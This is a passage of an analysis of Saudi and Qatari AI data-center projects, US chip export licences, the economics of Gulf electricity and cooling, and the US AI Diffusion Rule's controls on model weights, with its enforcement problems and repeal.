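| Project | Announced | Licensed by the US | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain and Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips, some for the US | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Some Blackwell chips, number unknown | Cloud service, size unknown |
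| Humain's 84 MW project | About 27,000 chips | No separate licence known | — | First 14 MW due to start in late 2026 |
| Riyadh and Dammam sites | Up to 100 MW at first | — | — | Due mid-2026, not confirmed |
| Amazon "AI Zone" | 150,000 chips | — | — | — |
| xAI data center | 500 MW | — | — | — |
| AMD and Cisco venture | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | — | Some AMD chips, number unknown | Yes, size unknown |
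| Qualcomm | 200 MW | — | — | Adobe moving its first work there |
| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW | — | — | Under construction |
| QAI in Qatar | Up to 100,000 chips | Agreed in principle to 2028 | — | — |
| American companies in Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips | Agreed in principle to 2028 | — | — |

Humain's target of 1.7 GW for 2027 is also hard to believe given the projects that have dates. Even if the 84 MW project, the AMD expansion and the first part of Oxagon are all finished that year, they will total 434 MW, about a quarter of the target. Humain may be counting sites that have a grid connection but no chips. A second state loan, of up to SR1.4 billion, is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 GW.

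### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund set up QAI in December 2025 (Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica' as it races to catch up* (2026)). QAI formed a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build AI data centers in Qatar and possibly elsewhere.

On November 23, 2026, the US agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal's security requirements, which the department calls rigorous, cover physical access to the chips, remote access, and "know your customer" checks, which require sellers to verify who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance. The department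 has not published the detailed terms or named the American companies.

The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the 200,000 chips as going to data centers that American companies own. The department uses the word "operated", which is probably more reliable. Under that wording, QAI and Brookfield could own a building in which an American cloud company runs the computers. The US could still give orders to that company, and Qatar would get a share of the rent.

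By Soliman's ratio, 300,000 chips would need roughly 600 MW, and more if many of them are newer than Blackwell. QAI's third would need about 200 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion, so the Brookfield venture could afford it. Qatar's main constraint is time. The official report of a broader AI partnership, which Qatar and the US signed shortly before the approval, gave no sites, sums or dates (Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*). If QAI starts building in early 2027 and takes about as long as the UAE, its first halls will open around the end of 2028, when the approval expires.

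### A licence and a standing legal status

BIS can suspend or revoke an export licence without changing any regulation, and a buyer that wants more than the licensed amount must apply again. A standing status that exempts buyers from licensing is written into the regulations, so BIS must publish a new rule to remove it. The UAE has had such a status since July 2026, although for AI chips it covers only approved companies, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

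Humain's main problem is uncertainty. It has to plan power lines and buildings years ahead, but it cannot promise a customer 50,000 chips in 2028 without knowing whether the US will let it buy them. Lenders presumably take this into account.

Licences also give the US more control over how a data center is used, because it can attach conditions that still apply after the chips are delivered. Revoking a licence, however, does not switch off chips already there. Just Security points out that American limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE were licence conditions, so they lapsed when the UAE no longer needed licences. The US can still set such conditions on each new batch of chips for Saudi Arabia.

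Qatar's deal is somewhere in between. QAI and its partners have a number to plan with, but the US has promised only to authorize exports and could presumably withhold later batches if Qatar broke the security terms.

### Why Riyadh received less than Abu Dhabi

Humain and G42 received identical licences in November 2025, so later events probably explain the difference. The biggest change was the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official said this showed the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally. The UAE had also recognized Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords.

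The war cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel fought in it from the first day and does not have the UAE's status either (Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*). The UAE also lobbied harder. Its officials went directly to the White House after the war began and cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the US. They also indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned. Critics also point to a January 2025 deal in which Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

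Two other explanations, Saudi Arabia's ties to China and its smaller pledge to invest in the US, are weaker. Saudi Arabia has defense technology agreements with China, and Aramco has spoken openly about using Chinese AI models, but American officials were at least as worried about G42's Chinese connections. The Saudi investment pledge of $1 trillion is not much less than the UAE's $1.4 trillion.

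According to Just Security, the US is unlikely to be able to keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and both will probably ask for the same treatment. The Qatar deal may help Humain make its case, because QAI alone can expect almost three times as many chips as Humain's licence allows, despite having no comparable record of running a cluster.

### Will there be enough customers?

Humain's first customers are only modest evidence of demand, because Humain has invested in some of them. In November 2025 it announced that it had led a $900 million investment round in Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models. Luma said in early 2026 that it would start using Saudi computing capacity within weeks. Humain has also invested $3 billion in xAI, to which it hopes to rent data centre capacity. These deals do not show that a company without Saudi investment would choose to rent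 computing capacity in Saudi Arabia.

Nebius is a better sign, because it has its own customers worldwide and would be renting capacity to serve them. The unnamed American client would be another if it signs. Adobe is moving some of its regional work to Humain's Qualcomm chips, and the Saudi government and Aramco are likely to be steady users whatever foreign customers do. Humain also says it will sign customers before it builds and use their contracts to raise money, which should limit the number of empty data halls. It claims it can run AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the US.

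David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, gives a longer-term reason for demand in the UAE in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. He says companies are spreading their digital services across regions, as they did with supply chains, to guard against disruption. The same argument applies to Saudi Arabia.

Just Security's analysis is more pessimistic. It finds some signs of slackening demand for advanced chips in the region, where most new deals are about applying existing models rather than training new ones. It also notes that Humain's executives gave few specifics about their plans on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, and that some listeners mocked them online.

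The same analysis includes a rough calculation of the war's effect on profits. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital costs a year. On these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the US. At Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, the insurance alone would cost about $190 million a year per gigawatt.

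The calculation is for the UAE. Saudi Arabia is less likely to lose its AI specialists in a war, because more than half of them studied in the country, compared with about 15% of the UAE's. But it is still at risk. On October 10, 2026, the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's main airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference, where Amin was due to speak.

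On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. The tax would fall on the customers that Humain and Qatar most want. Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department approved up to 200,000 chips for American companies to use in Qatar.

So far, neither country has overbuilt. Humain has announced gigawatts but is probably running tens of megawatts, and QAI does not seem to be running anything large yet. Rather than overbuild, Humain is more likely to build a few hundred megawatts for existing customers and quietly drop or delay much of the rest. The power lines are a bigger financial risk, because the state is paying for connections for up to 1 GW before it knows how many chips the US will allow.

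## What cheap energy is worth to an AI cluster in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia is paying for those power lines partly because it expects cheap electricity to bring in customers. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, says the price of Saudi power cuts a data center's total cost of ownership by 20–30%, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*. That is hard to believe, because electricity makes up roughly a tenth of a large AI cluster's annual cost, so even free power would not save 20%. At realistic prices, the Gulf's advantage is about 4%, and the heat and war insurance can cancel most of that.

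### What a data center pays for electricity

Electricity prices vary widely within the Gulf. Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption* lists a special rate for cloud computing of 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour (kWh). According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021), the government approved the rate in 2021 for licensed public cloud operators. In Abu Dhabi, customers who connect directly to the transmission network, as a cluster of several hundred megawatts normally would, pay 6.3 cents until the end of 2027, according to TAQA Distribution's *Utility Tariff 2025* (2025). In Dubai, a large industrial user pays about 12 cents before tax, including the fuel surcharge in DEWA's *Slab Tariff*.

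American industrial customers have paid an average of 8–9 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in recent years, and less in the cheapest states. European businesses usually pay well over 10 cents.

| Customer | Local price per kWh | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi heavy user on the transmission network | 12 halalas | 3.2 |
| Saudi cloud computing | 18 halalas | 4.8 |
| Saudi industry | 20 halalas | 5.3 |
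| Abu Dhabi, on the transmission network | 23.1 fils | 6.3 |
| Abu Dhabi industry over 1 MW | 27.0 fils (36.6 at summer peak) | 7.4 (10.0) |
| Dubai, large industrial user | 44 fils | 12.0 |

The lowest Saudi electricity rate is for businesses whose electricity makes up at least 20% of operating costs, excluding raw materials. Whether an AI cluster qualifies depends on whether the chips' annual depreciation counts as an operating cost. Electricity is probably the largest expense in keeping the machines running, but its share falls to about 5% if depreciation is included.

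Power is also relatively cheap in Qatar, according to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*, but QAI does not appear to have announced what it will pay for electricity.

The largest customers may not pay published rates. Data centers in the UAE get their power through long-term contracts with state buyers, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Abu Dhabi is also preparing a separate tariff that would charge data centers what their supply costs, so that households do not subsidise them. An official at its energy department wants prices "comparable to anywhere else in the world", according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi To Launch Dedicated Power Tariff For AI Data Centre Expansion*. Data centers would then get no discount relative to other countries.

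Data centers in the Gulf generally cannot choose their electricity supplier, because the rules do not let companies buy directly from a private power plant, according to Chambers. In Saudi Arabia, electricity costs "whatever the government wants it to be", Pierre Pinson of Imperial College London says in Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch*. The government could therefore raise the price later, which is presumably why the Saudi communications ministry now offers to fix tariffs for 15 years.

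### What the gas is worth

Gas supplies about 71% of the UAE's electricity. The gas can be valued at the cost of extracting it, the price the state charges power plants, or the price it would earn abroad. Argus Media put the Saudi domestic price at about $2.15 per million British thermal units (Btu), compared with more than $12 in Europe and Asia. An efficient gas plant burns about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so the fuel for each kilowatt-hour costs about 1.5 cents at the Saudi price and 8.4 cents at $12.

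The state does not necessarily lose cash by selling gas at $2.15, because gas that comes up with oil can cost very little to extract, although gas from fields drilled for it alone costs more. The state does give up export income. A cluster with 1 GW of IT power and 30% overhead would need about 80 trillion Btu a year, worth roughly $960 million at $12 and $170 million at $2.15. If liquefying and shipping the gas costs $3–4 per million Btu, an exporter such as Qatar would forgo around $500 million a year by selling it at the Saudi price. The customer would save less than that compared with a typical American site, so Qatar would do better to export the gas and pay the customer the amount it would have saved, provided Qatar had spare export capacity.

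Saudi Arabia does not export much gas, so the exports it gives up to generate power are mostly oil. Its crude costs less than $10 a barrel to produce, and an older oil-fired plant burns about 1.7 barrels per megawatt-hour. The oil burned for each kWh therefore costs under 2 cents to produce, but would earn about 12 cents if exported at $70 a barrel. At a tariff of 4.8 cents, burning exportable oil for a data center makes sense only if the kingdom earns the difference elsewhere, for example from renting out the chips. According to Argus Media, Saudi Arabia is converting or retiring 23 GW of plants that burn oil and other liquid fuels.

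Abu Dhabi's prices look closer to the full cost. ADDC, a local distributor since merged into TAQA Distribution, describes the 8-cent rate for government customers as the actual cost of supply. Customers on the transmission network do not use the local wires, so their 6.3-cent rate may not include much of a subsidy.

Nuclear power is harder to price because the UAE's Barakah plant sells its electricity to the state buyer under a contract whose price does not seem to be public. Barakah's four reactors supplied about 20% of the country's electricity in 2024. Existing customers already use that output, so new clusters will mostly depend on new gas and solar plants.

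### Solar power around the clock

Solar power in the Gulf is extremely cheap during the day, but a cluster also needs power at night. A Dubai solar project won its contract in 2023 at 1.62 cents per kWh, according to DEWA, the emirate's utility.

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewables company, is building a plant with EWEC, the state company that buys all the emirate's power, that will combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a constant 1 GW. Full batteries could supply that gigawatt for 19 hours. According to The National's *Masdar secures funding for $6.1bn 'round-the-clock' clean energy project* (2026), the project costs $6.1 billion and covers 90 square kilometres. That is more than three times the area of the UAE-US AI Campus. Work began in October 2025, the financing closed in July 2026, and Masdar expects to start operating the plant in 2027.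 According to PV Tech's *Masdar hits financial close on 5.2GW/19GWh 'round-the-clock' solar-plus-storage project*, the power is expected to go to AI data centers, but the partners have not announced a supply agreement.

Masdar calls the tariff "globally competitive". *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, estimates the cost at 7 cents per kWh in one place and 7–8 cents in another. The 7-cent figure assumes a 5% cost of capital and a 20-year life. Almost all the money is spent at the start, so the result depends heavily on interest rates. At an 8% cost of capital, the same plant would need to earn about 8.5 cents per kWh.

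Seven cents is more than Abu Dhabi's large customers pay now, but less than the fuel alone would cost a gas plant at export prices. For a comparable plant near Las Vegas, Dardour and colleagues calculate 11.3 cents in 2025 and 7.7 cents by 2030, so American developers may soon be able to build something similar for not much more. The Las Vegas figures are for a plant that meets 95% of demand. Data centers need more than that, so they would also need backup power.

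In Abu Dhabi the backup is gas. TAQA, the state utility group, is building a 1 GW gas plant for data centers for AED 3.6 billion (about $980 million), according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025). That is about a sixth of the cost of the solar project, though the gas plant also has fuel costs. Zawya's *TAQA reports net income of AED 7.5bln for full year 2025* puts the combined cost of the two plants and related grid works at about $10 billion, of which nearly $3 billion would be for the grid.

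### How much cheap power saves

Take a cluster the size of Stargate UAE, with 1,000 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Suppose that cooling and other overhead add 30%, that the cluster runs at full load all year, and that its owner spreads the capital cost over five years.

1. The site draws 1,000 MW × 1.3 = 1,300 MW.
2. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 11.4 terawatt-hours (TWh).
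3. At 5 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about $570 million a year. At 8 cents, it costs $910 million.
4. The capital cost is $37.9 billion ÷ 5, or about $7.6 billion a year.
5. At 8 cents, capital and power together cost $8.5 billion a year. Paying 5 cents instead saves $340 million, or 4%.

The calculation leaves out interest, staff and land. Including them would make the saving a smaller share of the total.

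The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the saving as a share of annual cost at the more expensive site.

| Assumption | Saving per year | Share of annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | $342 million | 4.0% |
| Overhead of 20% | $315 million | 3.7% |
| Overhead of 50% | $394 million | 4.6% |
| 5 cents against 6 | $114 million | 1.4% |
| 5 cents against 15 | $1,139 million | 12.3% |
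| Capital spread over three years | $342 million | 2.5% |
| Capital spread over eight years | $342 million | 6.0% |
| Average load of 70% | $239 million | 2.9% |

The value of cheap Gulf power depends mostly on the price gap with the alternative site. It is a serious advantage over an expensive European site where electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it hardly matters when the alternative is a cheap American state. If a developer expects to replace its chips after three years, the capital cost per year rises so much that electricity becomes a minor expense.

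Electricity alone would account for Amin's 20% only if a customer paying 5 cents in Saudi Arabia would otherwise pay about 23 cents elsewhere. Amin may have left out the cost of the chips or counted other Saudi incentives. *AI and Energy*, a study by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues from a Saudi research center, reaches a more modest conclusion: the cost of data centers in the kingdom depends most on how fully operators use them and how efficient the hardware is, and only moderately on tariffs and cooling overhead.

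### Heat and water

The example assumes the same overhead everywhere, which favors the Gulf. Temperatures at the Abu Dhabi site can reach 50°C, and cooling takes more electricity in hot air. If a Gulf site needs 40% overhead and an American one 20%, the saving falls from $342 million to about $230 million, with electricity at 5 cents in the Gulf and 8 cents in the US. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses 20% for a new site run by a large cloud company and 80% for an ordinary company data center in a hot climate. At 80% in the Gulf, almost the whole saving would disappear, but a new AI cluster should need much less overhead.

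Operators can cut their electricity bills by cooling servers with evaporating water, but in the Gulf much of that water has to come from the sea. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 GPUs with 1.31 MW of IT power. Assuming that evaporative cooling takes 1.8–3.0 litres per kWh of computing, they calculated that the cluster would use 20.6–34.3 million litres a year in the UAE. With immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity, it would use 0.57 million litres.

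The study uses the upper end of the range as its headline figure for the UAE because the climate is arid. It relies on regional averages and published chip specifications rather than measurements at a real site, and it describes its results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The choice of cooling system matters far more than any of these uncertainties.

Scaled up to 1,000 MW, evaporative cooling would use 16–26 billion litres of water a year. Roughly 90,000–140,000 UAE residents would use the same amount at the average of 500 litres a day given by Syed and colleagues. Immersion cooling would use about 0.4 billion litres a year. Epoch AI lists the cooling system at Stargate UAE as unknown, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to the site's water use.

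Water would make up well under 1% of the cluster's annual cost. At Abu Dhabi's industrial rate of AED 7.84 per 1,000 litres, water for evaporative cooling would cost $34–56 million a year, and recycled water would cost less than a quarter of that.

Syed and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which cooling needs desalinated water, desalination needs energy, and producing that energy adds to emissions. This effect is small if the plants are modern. Reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane, takes about 3–4 kWh per 1,000 litres, so even 26 billion litres would need only about 0.1 TWh, less than 1% of the cluster's own electricity. Older plants that boil seawater use several times more energy, and the Gulf still has many of them. Dependence on desalination is a more serious worry, because if an attack stopped a plant, a cluster that relied on its water would compete with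 households for what was left.

### What the war did to the advantage

In late 2025, a few months before the strikes on Amazon's data centers, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute asked why anyone would build an expensive facility that could be "a pile of rubble tomorrow" (Mint). Just Security assumes war insurance of about $190 million a year for a cluster like Stargate UAE, which is more than half of the $342 million saving. If the Gulf site also needs more cooling, as above, only about $40 million remains, or half a percent of annual cost. The insurance rate is an assumption and could fall if the conflict ends, but a fairly small rise would cancel the remaining saving.

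The war also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Dardour and colleagues say shook fossil fuel markets worldwide. When prices abroad rise, a Gulf government gives up more export revenue by using its gas at home. But when tankers cannot leave, that gas has no foreign buyer, so using it at home costs the state very little. The power supply is also vulnerable to damage. The UAE gets part of its gas by pipeline from Qatar, so its power plants depend on infrastructure in a second country that was within Iran's range. Solar panels need no fuel, but they are as exposed to attack as other infrastructure in the desert.

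Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timeline was still on track despite the war, according to Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026).

### Speed, land and state money

If cheap electricity is worth so little, the Gulf may attract developers because they can get a gigawatt there at all. A finished $37.9 billion cluster loses about $21 million of its value each day it waits for a grid connection, assuming it loses its value evenly over five years. Sixteen days of waiting would cost as much as a year of cheap electricity saves.

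Gulf governments sell speed accordingly. MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), a brochure from the Saudi communications ministry, offers:

- 12.8 GW of available power, with a full grid connection in less than 27–30 months
- more than 80 square kilometres of land, which the state allocates in under two months
- building permits within two months of submitting a master plan
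- long-term state financing, and no customs duty on GPUs for qualifying projects

In Abu Dhabi, one state company forecasts demand and orders new power plants, and it sped up the Al Dhafra gas plant for data centers. Power plants and transmission lines there generally do not need public hearings. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told Mint that cheap energy, deep pockets and governments that do not have to worry about local opposition made "a relatively compelling combination".

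American developers have a harder time because residents can fight a project at hearings and in court, and a new power line may cross many jurisdictions. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of TransWest Express, a 732-mile line from Wyoming to the Southwest that took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The paper also notes that since 2010 the US has added only about 1 GW of generating capacity a year on average, compared with 50 GW in China.

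The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by MENA TECH, estimates that American data centers will use 325–580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The increase is equivalent to 17–46 GW running constantly, which the US could not supply at the historical rate. But that rate is weak evidence of what the US can build, because it is net of plant closures and American electricity demand barely grew for most of the period. TransWest is also an extreme comparison, since a data center can often be built near existing power plants and avoid a new long-distance line.

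American developers can also get around many shortages by spending more. Waiting times for many gas turbines have reached five to seven years, according to Dardour and colleagues, but a solar plant with batteries takes one to two years once it has its permits and grid connection. Even at the 11.3 cents a kilowatt-hour they estimate for Las Vegas, power for the cluster in the example would cost $1.3 billion a year, and the whole cluster would cost about 9% more to own and run than one in the Gulf at 5 cents. A company racing its competitors would probably accept that. Power shortages are therefore likely to delay particular American sites and make them more expensive, without setting a firm limit on how much the US can build.

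It isn't clear that the Gulf is faster in practice. According to the Saudi brochure, a full grid connection takes up to two and a half years, longer than the largest AI data centers take to build from scratch by Epoch AI's count. Stargate UAE had not opened 18 months after its announcement. After five years of rapid growth, Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures cited by Fortune. Data centers in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Chambers, expected them to use a little over 6 TWh a year by 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use almost twice that at full load, so the forecast apparently assumes that much of it will not be running by then.

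State money may be the bigger attraction. If a Gulf government lends the full $37.9 billion at one percentage point below the market rate, the borrower saves $379 million in the first year, more than it saves on electricity. But state money has limits too, and Fortune reports that Humain is looking for outside investors as Saudi Arabia cuts its spending. Kalra and colleagues use Neom, the planned Saudi desert city, to show how a Gulf state can push ahead with a project that private investors avoid. Neom's estimated cost rose to $1 trillion even as the government scaled back the plans.

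## Controls on the trained model: the AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Gulf governments can offer land, power and money, but the chips in their clusters are mostly American, and so are many of the models that will run on them. The United States has twice tried to extend its export controls from chips to trained models. In January 2025 BIS claimed authority over the weights of very large models, including those that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. This rule covered far more companies than the later order, but BIS never enforced its claim over weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

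### Country groups and computing caps

The rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued it a week before President Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but how hard the licence was to get, or to avoid needing, depended on the country:

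- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, kept easy access. Companies based there generally needed no licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- For China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, the existing near-ban stayed in place.
- Everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, could expect licences up to a national cap and refusals after that.

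Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the partners, so Poland and Portugal had the same status as the UAE.

Data center operators could get more chips by applying to become "validated end users", companies that BIS had checked in advance. A company from a partner country could get one approval for sites around the world. A company from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country, and the host government needed an arrangement with the United States. The table converts the main limits into H100s.

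| Limit for middle-group countries | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved local company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

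Stargate UAE would have exceeded the national cap. Its first 200 MW alone should have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as the cap allowed. If BIS had approved G42, these first 200 MW would have just fitted within the company limit for late 2026. The full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, would have been more than six times the limit for 2027. BIS had not set limits for later years, so it might have allowed more by the time the cluster was finished.

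American ownership would not have solved the problem, because an approved American company could keep at most half of its AI computing power outside the United States, a quarter outside the partner countries, and 7% in any one non-partner country. To put 2 million H100-equivalents in the UAE, it would have needed about 29 million in total, almost twice what Epoch AI estimates customers worldwide had received by late 2025.

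BIS set the company limits to keep these clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Approved operators also had to report their chips site by site twice a year, vet their staff, and keep guards or intrusion sensors around the building. They needed permission from BIS to train a model above the rule's size threshold outside the partner countries, but not to run one for customers. Under the rule, OpenAI could have served its models from Stargate UAE but would have needed permission to train its next one there.

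### Item 4E091

The rule also created item 4E091 on the list of controlled goods and technology. The item covered the weights of models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The count included later fine-tuning but not data collection or preparation.

This control would still have been needed with the chip caps in place, because a country at its cap could have trained a controlled model if it put all its chips in one cluster. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS nevertheless meant the cap to keep such countries short of the frontier, and in practice the chips would probably have gone to many different buyers.

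Published weights were exempt, whatever the model's size. A developer could also train a published model further, using up to 2×10^25 operations, or more in some cases, without making the result subject to the controls. At the time, BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that small companies and safety researchers gained more from open models than attackers did.

Closed models were exempt too if they were no more capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal them. The threshold would therefore rise whenever any developer published a stronger model, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls on American models by publishing a stronger model of its own.

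It is uncertain how far this would have gone by now. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. That suggests the strongest American models would still have been subject to the control. But 4E091 compared models by their scores on a mix of common benchmarks, so a closed model with unusual hacking skills and ordinary scores elsewhere could have fallen outside it.

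The exemption for published weights also meant that a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Riyadh could lawfully publish them for everybody. The operators' conditions, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), expressly allowed intentional publication.

### How the rule claimed authority over weights produced abroad

BIS could already control weights that an American company sent out of the United States. To reach weights that had never been there, it added a new foreign direct product rule. For a model trained in Abu Dhabi, the claim worked as follows:

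1. A factory in Taiwan makes a chip that is subject to the EAR under the older foreign direct product rule.
2. A data center in Abu Dhabi installs the chip. The new rule treated the data center as a "plant" and its chips and servers as "major components" of that plant.
3. A company trains a model there. If the weights met the terms of 4E091, they counted as a product of the plant and became subject to the EAR themselves.
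4. The company wants to send the weights to another country, or to a different company in the UAE. It needed a licence for either, wherever the weights were going, unless the recipient qualified for an exception.
5. BIS looks at where the recipient has its headquarters. If that was outside the partner countries, BIS would normally refuse.

The United States claimed jurisdiction over the weights of large models trained abroad on American chips, and further training on other chips would not have ended that jurisdiction.

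If the software company imagined earlier were Japanese, it could have trained its model in the Gulf and taken the weights home without a licence. A Brazilian company would probably have had to leave the weights in the Gulf, but it could still have sold access to the model over the internet, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on such access.

OpenAI, similarly, could have moved its own weights to Abu Dhabi if the site met the security standards. Giving them to G42 would have required a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused.

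### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS mainly argued that a single theft could do permanent damage. A terrorist group with a copy of the weights could use all of the model's capabilities and more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons. BIS also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. It applied the control to foreign models because weights from a data center abroad were as dangerous as weights from an American one. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the weights spread.

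Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided in a public statement on the day BIS released it. The company argued that the rule would do nothing for American security, would weaken American companies against foreign competitors, and would control technology already found in gaming computers. The last point was exaggerated. The rule did cover the fastest gaming cards, but it also widened an exception that allowed their export to most of the world without a licence. The argument about competition was stronger, because a country that reached its cap would have had good reason to look for another supplier.

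Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in the middle group also objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The threshold in 4E091 also had a technical weakness, because it did not count the computing that a model uses for each answer, an increasing source of performance gains. BIS chose to count training operations because developers fix a computing budget before training starts and because more computing generally produces a better model, but it admitted that better measures might appear.

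### Could BIS have enforced it abroad?

BIS would have had trouble learning that a controlled model existed. Developers could decide for themselves whether their weights met the terms of 4E091. The rule warned cloud companies that helped a customer from outside the partner countries train such a model to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. Operators' chip reports would have shown how many machines a site had, but not what anyone computed on them. At 40% utilisation, the first phase of Stargate UAE could perform 10^26 operations in under two weeks. An American or local operator would notice a customer who took over the whole cluster for that long, but a local operator might have no reason to tell the US government.

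Stopping someone from copying a model would have been even harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 40 minutes. If a connection was fast enough for the weights to leak in six months or less, the AI Diffusion Rule required the operator to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a 2.8-terabyte file, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second. The restriction is a sensible defence against thieves, but it does little to stop the model's owner, who can copy the file.

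Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models with strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition in the 1990s. Those controls failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Closed weights are easier to protect than encryption was, because reproducing them from a paper takes thousands of chips, but the comparison holds once a copy escapes.

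BIS's remaining option is to punish the foreign company. It could impose a fine, but it would struggle to collect if the company had no assets, staff or customers in the United States. Putting the company on the Entity List would hurt a developer that planned to train a larger model next year, but not one that only wanted to run its existing model on chips it already owned.

BIS could probably have enforced the weights control best through the host government. The UAE wanted hundreds of thousands more chips, and under the rule BIS could withdraw approvals if the arrangement between the two governments broke down, so Abu Dhabi would have had good reason to police its tenants. The weights control therefore depended on the chip control, and would have been weakest against a company in a country that wanted few American chips or could get others.

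### Non-enforcement and repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, though many accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, treat the announcement as the repeal.

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule for review, then withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement that Commerce would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the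 Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

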